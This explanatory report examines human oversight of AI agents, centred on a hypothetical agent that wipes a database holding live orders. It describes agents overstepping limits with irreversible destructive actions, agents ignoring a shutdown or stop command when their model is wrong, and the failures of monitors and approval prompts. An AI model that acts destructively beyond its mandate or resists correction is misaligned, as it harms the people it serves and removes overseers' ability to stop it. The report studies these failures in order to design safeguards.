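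Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that, as soon as new information arrives, decides which old entries it invalidates and marks them as stale. With GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, the system raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%. The system is a prototype evaluated on its designers' own test, but the result suggests that better record-keeping can matter more than a better model. At the shop, the equivalent would be a program that marks every entry about db-1 and db-2 as unconfirmed whenever anyone moves a database.

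Agents can also find useful evidence and not act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On the AppWorld test, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but used it in fewer than 7%. They may have had other reasons to avoid what looked like a shortcut. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the server agent would have stopped if it had seen new orders on db-2.

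### Values that change during a task

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) studied the server problem almost directly by changing a value after an agent had seen it but before the agent acted. In one task, the agent booked a clinic appointment whose location changed during the booking. The other task tested the effect of an outdated rule by changing a policy's payment limit while the agent approved insurance claims. The correct payment was the smaller of the current limit and the claim minus the deductible. For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, an agent that relied on the old limit of $1,000 would approve $800, although the new limit allowed only $500.

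The change happened in every run, and the agent could always go back to the original page. The researchers varied only what they showed the agent just before its final decision.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
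| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 checked the insurance policy again without prompting, but it almost never caught the clinic's change of location, even with a reminder. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, and the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. That wording may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The samples are small. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, the clinic result was still statistically significant, but the improvement for Sonnet 5 was not.

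This suggests that the shop would do better to show the agent the newest order times immediately before a wipe than to tell it to "verify that db-2 is a standby". A company can build that step into the procedure without relying on the agent's curiosity or confidence. Like the order-time script, it works only for changes that somebody has anticipated.

### People have outdated knowledge too

People's knowledge also goes out of date, and they don't always notice. The engineer on call believed that db-2 was a standby, just as the agent did. Her belief had no entropy score or expiry date that anyone could check. She might have read about the move in a message the week before and forgotten it by Tuesday.

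A connected system may learn of a change before the people supervising it do. Claude and Google's chatbot gave correct answers about Maduro on the morning of the raid, presumably before many people had heard the news. An agent with access to the website's settings could have found the live database in less than a second, while the engineer on call would have had to wake a colleague.

Noticing changes should therefore not be reserved for people as a general rule. A system is usually the better choice for noticing a change that leaves a trace in data it can read, provided the procedure requires it to check. People are better placed to notice changes they made themselves and have not yet recorded, such as the lawyers' instruction or the move of the orders in its first few minutes.

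### What waiting for a person is worth

A system that suspects a gap in its information still has to decide whether to act or defer, by waiting for a human decision or yielding to one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this choice mathematically. In their model, a robot aims to benefit a person but is uncertain whether a particular action would do so. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

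Let u be the action's value to the person, where doing nothing has a value of zero. Acting at once is worth the average value, E[u]. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting for her decision is worth E[max(u, 0)], because she replaces each negative outcome with zero. This is never less than E[u], so a robot that is unsure of u gains from not disabling its off switch.

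Suppose the machine may hold live data, so a rebuild is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1, and the delay from waiting subtracts 0.5.

- Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.5 = 8.5.

The system should wait. Suppose, however, that its information is out of date and it estimates the probability of the bad case at only 0.001. It calculates that acting is worth 9.99 − 0.06 = 9.93 and waiting is worth 9.99 − 0.5 = 9.49, so it acts. The true probability is still 0.1, so acting is worth 5.5 less on average than waiting, but the system's calculation doesn't show this. With these numbers, a system waits only if it estimates the probability of the bad case at more than 0.5/60, or about 0.8%.

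In the original game, the robot is unsure what the person wants, whereas the server agent knew what the shop wanted but was wrong about a machine. The same calculation applies because u depends on both preferences and facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a robot that knows a person's preferences perfectly can choose a disastrous action if it lacks a key fact that she has.

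The value of waiting also depends on the person. If she misses half of the bad cases, waiting is worth 9 − 3 − 0.5 = 5.5, which is still better than acting. The table extends the example to other reviewers, assuming that they never stop a good rebuild.

| Who decides | Share of bad cases stopped | Value of waiting (acting is worth 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | 8.5 |
| A reviewer who misses half | 50% | 5.5 |
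| A reviewer as alert as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands | 13.6% | 3.3 |
| A reviewer who sees only what the agent sees | 0% | 2.5 |

The last row describes the engineer on call, so asking her took time and prevented nothing. Asking is even less useful when reviewers also refuse good actions. If the reviewer who misses half of the bad cases also refused more than about 28% of the good ones, the system would do better to act alone.

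*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. It also proves that a robot that is certain how much the person values its action should wait for the person's decision only if the person never makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

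Expiry dates can prompt a system to check information it would otherwise treat as current. Suppose the shop moves its main database about once every two years, at unpredictable times. The chance that the inventory entry is wrong then grows by roughly 1 in 730 for each day since the last confirmation. It passes the 0.8% threshold after about six days and reaches about 1.2% after nine, so an agent that accounted for the entry's age would have asked before wiping db-2. The estimate could be badly wrong in a month when the shop is reorganising its servers, but it would still be better than assuming the entry had no chance of being wrong, as the inventory implied.

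### Obedience under a wrong model

As a system learns what a person values, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its reason to defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and uses the orders to estimate what the person values. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and compares the value this robot achieves with that achieved by a robot that follows every order.

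If a robot's model is right and the person giving it orders sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by inferring her preferences than by always obeying her. Always obeying is optimal only if she never makes mistakes. A robot that infers her preferences can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best choice.

When the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, however, the robot is less obedient than it should be, and blind obedience may achieve more. If the server agent had no way to represent the lawyers' rule about preserving copies, an engineer's refusal to let it rebuild a full standby would look like a mistake, because nothing in its model would make refusal the better choice. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient.

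Milli and colleagues propose a partial test for features missing from a robot's model of a person's preferences. A robot that uses one standard method to estimate those preferences should almost always follow the person's first order. If it is about to disobey that order, it has reason to suspect its model and obey. They recommend designing robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

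Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is more pessimistic. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game, and Carey constructed cases within it where a programmer's error in the reward function removes the system's incentive to follow a shutdown command. A safety mechanism that depends on the whole model being right may therefore fail when people need it. Carey wants systems to accept shutdown under weaker assumptions, such as that engineers have correctly built one small, verified module.

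The rebuild example shows how this can happen without hostility or an instinct for survival. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to stop, and the agent believes that she stops half of the bad rebuilds and 1% of the good ones. Ignoring her is worthwhile if the chance of a bad rebuild is below 10/70, or about 14%. An agent that starts with the correct estimate of 10% will raise it to 85% after her command and stop. An agent that starts with 0.1% will raise its estimate only to about 5%, conclude that she has probably made a mistake, and wipe the disk. ChatGPT's response to the news about Maduro had a similar structure, although nobody knows whether it resulted from such a calculation.

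*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a system of this kind can be relied on to shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person doesn't request shutdown needlessly and that the system knows what the person has observed. A context gap often violates the second condition. For example, the engineer who moved the orders has seen something the agent has not.

### Deference as a fixed requirement

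Developers can instead require a system to accept correction whether or not it has doubts. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

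Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. A model may object, or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist correction through deception or sabotage. Anthropic wants this priority to hold regardless of how uncertain the model is about its own judgement. This is an alternative to the off-switch game, in which a system's willingness to be switched off depends entirely on its uncertainty.

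A fixed requirement to stop when told sometimes prevents good actions. In the rebuild example, obeying a mistaken stop loses 10, while ignoring a justified one loses 60. The requirement therefore accepts a small loss to guard against a larger one when a system is wrong and sure of itself. The same reasoning doesn't support obeying every instruction to proceed, since a mistaken approval destroyed the orders. Both companies' rules fit this difference because they concern control and correction more than general obedience.

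Writing the requirement down does not ensure that a system will follow it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two approaches that do not rely on uncertainty. Designers can adjust the rewards so that a system is indifferent to being shut down, or build it to plan as if shutdown will never happen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) explains why ordinary reward maximisation is not enough, using an impossibility result for settings where shutdown earns nothing and the reward function rewards outcomes that people consider catastrophic. Current language models are not simple reward maximisers, so the result doesn't predict what Claude or a Microsoft model would do. It does show that obedience to a stop command has to be a separate design goal, with its own tests.

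Even a system that always obeyed would have wiped db-2, because nobody told it to stop. A duty to accept correction protects the order data only after a person has noticed the problem. Until then, the company needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the system's beliefs, such as the age of the inventory entry.

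## Deciding which actions wait for a human decision

An expired inventory entry can make the server agent stop and ask before a wipe. The company still has to decide which other actions should wait for a person, because each request takes someone's time and most actions are harmless.

### When advance approval pays

Approval beforehand is worth its cost when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

- p is the chance that the action would do harm.
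- d is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops.
- L is the loss from a harmful action.
- c is the cost of one review.
- f is the false-stop rate, the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake.
- G is the value of a good action.

The left side is the average loss that approval prevents. An action is harmful with probability p, the reviewer stops a harmful action with probability d, and stopping one saves L. The right side is the average cost of requiring approval. The company pays c for every review and loses G whenever the reviewer refuses a good action.

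Suppose that one in 200 of the server agent's rebuilds would destroy live data, so p is 0.5%, and that each of these would cause a $40,000 loss. The reviewer stops 60% of the harmful rebuilds, but she also refuses 2% of the good ones, which are worth $200 each. Each review costs $10.

- Benefit: 0.005 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $120
- Cost: $10 + 0.995 × 0.02 × $200 = about $14

Approval is clearly worthwhile here, but either of two changes would make it cost more than it saves. If the storage system kept the contents of wiped disks, a mistaken rebuild might cost only $500 to undo, and the benefit of approval would fall to $1.50. If the loss stayed at $40,000 but tired reviewers caught only 5% of the harmful rebuilds, the benefit would be $10. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point is a loss of about $4,660 per mistaken rebuild, or a detection rate of about 7%.

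The formula evaluates each request separately, so it leaves out the effect of one request on the next. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For a $40,000 wipe, that drop would reduce the benefit of requiring approval from $34 to $10. Fifty prompts about harmless commands would therefore cost the company $24 each time a wipe request followed, plus the time spent answering them.

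### Making actions reversible

Keeping wiped data for 30 days often does more good than adding another reviewer. But the wipe is reversible only if the recovery procedure works and someone discovers the error within those 30 days. Even then, restoring the disk won't undo everything that may have happened in the meantime, such as the website sending customers emails based on week-old orders.

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API. If that is about right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action and leave more than 99% of an agent's actions uninterrupted. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classifications, and Claude judged each action separately. A series of actions may be irreversible as a whole even if each one could be reversed.

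### Approval, veto, monitoring or later review

Approval beforehand is one of four points at which a person can decide.

| When the person decides | Where it fits | Example at the online shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action (approval) | The harm would be sudden, large and hard to undo | Wiping a disk when no copy remains | Nothing happens until someone answers |
| During a set waiting time (veto) | The same kind of harm is possible, but leaving the action undone would also do damage | Switching the website to a standby database when the main one is failing | Silence counts as consent |
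| While the action runs (live monitoring) | Harm builds up slowly enough for someone to stop it partway | Moving customer records to a new system in batches | Someone has to be watching |
| Afterwards (later review) | The company can undo the harm cheaply | Rebuilding a standby when the storage system keeps the old contents | The review may come too late to undo anything |

The company can choose the type of oversight according to the damage a mistake would cause. If it can easily undo the mistake, later review is enough, as long as the review happens while the mistake can still be undone. If it can't, but the damage would build up gradually, someone should monitor the action and have a safe way to stop it. If the damage would be sudden and lasting, the company should require approval whenever the formula supports it. A veto period should replace approval only when leaving a request unanswered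 would itself cause harm.

A veto also prevents less than approval does, because it works only if someone reads the notice in time. If the engineer on call saw only half the notices within ten minutes, the $120 benefit would fall to $60. A full standby can usually wait until morning, so the company has little reason to choose a veto over approval for a rebuild.

Sometimes an action could cause a large loss, but requiring approval still fails the formula's test because the reviewer catches almost no mistakes. The company should then give the reviewer better information, make the action reversible or forbid it, rather than let the agent act alone.

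Most organisations will apply such a rule to categories of action, since nobody can estimate six numbers for each command. The Pentagon's September 2026 guidance, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that are critical to security or safety. Categories are easy to check but can be too coarse. "Rebuilding a standby" sounds like routine maintenance, but it was the most dangerous thing the agent could have done on Tuesday night.

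The pause should also happen whether or not the agent chooses to stop. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose listing what the agents may do and the human checkpoints in a specification, and having separate software enforce it. At the shop, the storage system could block a disk wipe until an engineer approved it.

### When the estimate is out of date

The company estimated p from earlier rebuilds, when the inventory was correct. By Tuesday night, the chance that rebuilding db-2 would destroy live orders was close to 100%. The detection rate had fallen close to zero because the request repeated the inventory's error. The engineer's approval was therefore worth almost nothing, although the formula valued it at $120. Zhu and Cai list such changes in conditions among the things that published benchmark results typically miss, so a better test score would not have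 solved the problem.

A safety margin helps with ordinary uncertainty about p. If the 0.5% comes from one harmful rebuild in 200, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The company should use the higher figure in the formula before it exempts anything from approval. A rebuild that costs $500 to undo would still be exempt, because approval would save only about $7. Approval would become worthwhile at a p of about 4.6%.

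No reasonable margin covers a jump from 0.5% to nearly 100%, so the company needs a trigger that cancels the exemption when the conditions behind the estimate change. If the company moves a database, replaces the order system or installs a new version of the agent, the exempted actions should require approval again until someone has rechecked the estimate.

Some changes will go unreported, so the trigger should also depend on time. At one database move every two years, the chance that an inventory entry is wrong grows by roughly 0.14 percentage points a day, from the original 0.5% to 4.6% after about 30 days. Even a reversible rebuild should therefore wait for approval if nobody has confirmed the entry for a month.

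The trigger has to improve detection as well. Sending the engineer on call another request without the order times would only add a delay.

### How people use approval prompts

Coding agents provide the best field data on approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Comparing permission requests with plans is more informative. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

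People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each covers a whole job. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so attention may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that a company should ask for approval where people have a real choice to make. But approving a plan doesn't settle every later step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

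Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. They point out that the user of an agent has two roles at once. She wants to finish her own work, and she has to judge whether each step is safe, often while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. (The next section covers the research on vigilance.)

Many users respond by turning the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. A company whose policy requires human approval should therefore check its engineers' settings before assuming that they still see the prompts.

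As users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction, which is the kind of help the server agent needed. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent can also stop and ask a human. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to request approval. Such questions help when the agent is uncertain, but the server agent was not uncertain about db-2.

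On the public interface, people had some part in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% of those in complex ones. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users may do more of the complex work. A company therefore can't assume that people supervise difficult tasks more closely just because more can go wrong in them.

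### What replaced the prompts

Auto mode, which began to replace Claude Code's default prompts in August, sends only some actions to the automated check. According to Anthropic, actions that only read information go ahead at once. So do edits to files inside the project, because users can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the check. This divides actions by reversibility, much like the proposal above for the shop.

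The check runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower review that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the review cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of misses to 17%.

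The formula helps show when that exchange is a good one. If both rates applied to the server agent and each false stop lost the full $200, then for a $40,000 wipe the filter alone would be worth about $170 each time and the full check about $165. For a $500 mistake, the filter alone would lose about $15, while the full check would gain about $1. A strict check therefore suits rare, destructive actions, and a more tolerant one everyday commands. The miss rates come from only 52 actions, so the small difference for the wipe is unreliable. False stops also lose less than the full $200 in practice, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

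In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. "Clean up the PR", for example, is not permission to overwrite a project's history. The server agent's procedure would have created a similar problem, since it included rebuilding standbys. The check also doesn't see the results the agent's tools return, which protects it from malicious text but would hide any order times the agent had looked up.

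Evidence from normal use also favours the check. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Claude Code still returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the person now reviews a few requests that follow repeated blocks instead of dozens of routine ones.

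### The use of force

Perhaps people should make some decisions regardless of the formula's result. The use of force is the most prominent example, though official policy on it is vaguer than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander may therefore exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

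The 2023 text may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. A Senate committee's draft defence bill, described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which concerns who is accountable for a strike more than who approves it.

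Military doctrine is moving away from advance approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April. In them, the Pentagon envisages a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

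By the rule for the online shop, live monitoring is a poor choice for actions that are both sudden and irreversible. It also requires someone to watch the system. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials for three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon's guidelines encourage such monitoring.

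International rules are no firmer. A draft UN text would have required a person to verify each target selected by AI before a strike, but American and Russian negotiators had that requirement removed in September, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the *Washington Post*.

Two months later, on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

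VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still had to decide which operations count as major. Under Bessent's wording, a general could order a campaign and let machines choose every target.

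In an earlier, narrower agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement is also clearer because it names one decision, so officials can at least tell when it applies.

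### Decisions about rights

Governments also reserve for humans some decisions about people's liberty and entitlements. The US Department of Homeland Security prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI output to arrest or search people, seize property, impose civil penalties or deny government benefits. However, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revision this autumn lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including these prohibitions. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and stay within the law and government-wide policy.

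The word "solely" weakens the protection further. An official could satisfy the rule by signing every denial the system recommends, without reading the files. The EU's planned requirement for biometric matches is more demanding because two competent people must separately confirm a match, each making their own comparison.

### Accountability and the cost of a worse decider

People who want to reserve such decisions for humans usually cite accountability. An official who orders a strike or refuses a benefit can explain the decision, face a court and lose her job. A machine can produce an explanation, but punishing it would mean little to the people it harmed. When a machine decides, its developers, the commander and the operator can each blame the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites scholars who expect accountability to become harder to trace as AI acts more autonomously.

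However, a commander can be held responsible for releasing an autonomous weapon over an area without choosing each target, just as the shop's manager can be held responsible for wipes he didn't approve one by one. To justify requiring a human decision in every case, supporters also need the premise that people are owed a hearing from someone who can understand their circumstances and decide differently. That premise is persuasive in the case of someone about to lose a benefit, but less so for the target of an air strike, who gets no hearing from a human pilot either.

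Critics reply that requiring human approval leads to more deaths when a machine would make fewer mistakes. Suppose human officers wrongly approve 3 strikes in every 100 and a machine would wrongly approve 2. Over 10,000 strikes, keeping the officers would mean 100 more wrongful strikes, and having someone to hold accountable would not help the people killed in them.

The arithmetic is right, but the error rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. The closest measured comparison, Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, involved software and took place under conditions the experimenters controlled. In war, an enemy tries to change the conditions, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer hold. Investigators may also never learn whether the system identified a target correctly.

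An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A hundred copies of one system with the same outdated map may all make the same mistake within minutes, whereas officers with different information will make different mistakes. With nuclear weapons, a better average could not make up for a single mistaken launch.

The critics are most convincing where a person has no time to decide, as in defence against incoming missiles. In other cases, reserving the decision for a person helps only if that person has enough time and information to refuse. The operator in the 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan had a doubt but no time to resolve it. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

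Governments can also get much of the benefit of a more accurate machine by letting it block strikes but not order them. If officers let 30% of wrongful targets through and the machine lets 20% through, only 6% would pass both, provided their errors were independent. The machine would also block some legitimate strikes, and the protection would shrink if it and the officers relied on the same outdated map. But a person would still order every strike and could be held accountable for it.

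## Checking that people can do the work left to them

An officer who must order every strike, or an engineer who must approve every disk wipe, prevents harm only if she can tell a bad request from a good one. The online shop's procedure required its engineer to approve rebuilds and assumed she could tell, but nobody checked whether she would refuse a wrong one.

The company would do better to treat that line of the procedure as a prediction that the engineer on call will notice and refuse in time if the agent asks to wipe a machine that holds live orders. It can then test that prediction. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, say that to be effective, an overseer must know enough about the situation, have the power to change the outcome, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. The engineer had the power to refuse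 and presumably wanted to do her job, but she knew too little, and nobody recorded how alert she was. Alertness and motivation also change over a shift, so a test at 10 a.m. would reveal little about how an engineer would perform at 3 a.m.

### Why supervising a machine is difficult

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses her skills and her awareness of the situation, so she is worst prepared for the emergencies she is there to manage. The system takes over the ordinary cases that gave her practice and leaves her the rare ones it can't handle. Several mechanisms contribute to this, and they need different remedies.

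Attention declines when nothing goes wrong for a long time, as Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes how supervisors consequently become less likely to notice critical information as automation becomes more reliable. For example, an engineer who has approved a hundred correct rebuilds has reason to expect that checking the next one will probably be a waste of time.

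Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of the relevant conditions around her. Someone who does a job by hand maintains it without trying, because each step requires it. A supervisor who only approves steps doesn't need it until something fails, and then she has to work out what is happening while the fault continues. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, researchers suspect that this is why operators can be slower or less accurate when they take back control than when they work without automation.

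Automation bias affects even people who have the information they need. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which a person follows the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she knows the evidence and follows the system anyway. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots could have checked the information they needed.

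The engineer on call didn't clearly show either form, because the request didn't include the order times. Even if the company adds them, she may approve the request without reading them. The sequence in which the screen shows information also matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system more often when they see its decision before forming their own.

Skills also fade without practice. An alert, well-informed and sceptical supervisor may still forget how to free space on a live database.

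### Does more automation make failures worse?

Together these mechanisms predict a trade-off that researchers call the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A more automated system should improve results while it works and leave people worse off when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action.)

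Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the ranks. The average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51. After the automation broke down and people had to work by hand, it was −0.34. The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. There the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90, although that figure comes from only two experiments. The server agent had the riskier kind of automation, because it chose the rebuild itself.

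Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of these experiments used students. Only four included anyone else. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) analyses an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

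Wickens and colleagues replied that a plant valve failed in this experiment, not the computer support, and software that helps crews manage faults may well help them with a stuck valve. They added that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

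The point about the valve matters most for the online shop, because on Tuesday night the agent itself was wrong. Experiments in which the automation fails are therefore the closer match. But neither side studied engineers on call, and the two sides disagree, so the company can't predict its own result from the degree of automation alone. It has to run a trial with its own staff, and the agent has to be wrong in some of the cases, because a trial with a broken server and a correct agent would be much easier to pass.

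### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran such a trial in nursing, described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

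Participants performed well when they had high concern for patients with an emergency and low concern for the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

The fall can exceed 100% because the measure is a difference between two average ratings. Suppose that, without AI, participants gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and patients who were fine an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 100% fall would close the gap. After a 120% fall, the emergency patients' average would be 0.6 points lower than that of the patients who were fine.

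The notes did little to prevent this, even when the data they highlighted contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Further analysis suggested that the participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, so they don't seem to have been lazy.

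Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated old cases on a screen instead of treating patients, so the exact percentages may not apply to an experienced ward team. The pattern still shows a problem with dividing work by comparing abilities. Unaided participants easily handled some cases that the algorithm got wrong, so a designer who had tested each separately would have expected people to correct its mistakes. But participants got those same cases wrong when they were shown a misleading prediction.

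An average would also have hidden the problem. If a tool improved performance by 60% in 95 of 100 cases and reduced it by 108% in the other five, the average would be a gain of about 52%. The average would stay positive until the tool misled people in more than a third of cases.

### Developers and graders

So far, research on people who supervise coding agents describes their habits and worries better than it measures how many errors they catch. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their own understanding of the code, and nine about outdated or incorrect context. But they did not want to watch everything, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

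*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing agents as early as configuration and planning, using improvised practices that keep changing. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put extra effort into the plan so they would have less to supervise later. Some had the agent ask them about missing details. Others had several agents work on the plan and treated disagreement as a sign of a weak assumption. They also kept the plan visible while the agent worked, because they did not trust it to remember the original instructions.

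This seems a sensible use of human attention. Asking "has anyone moved a database recently?" in a planning interview might have saved the shop's orders, if the agent had asked someone who knew. However, developers also take shortcuts after planning. Mitchell and colleagues report that some assume code is correct if it passes its tests, and that developers grow so distant from the code that they struggle to fix even simple problems.

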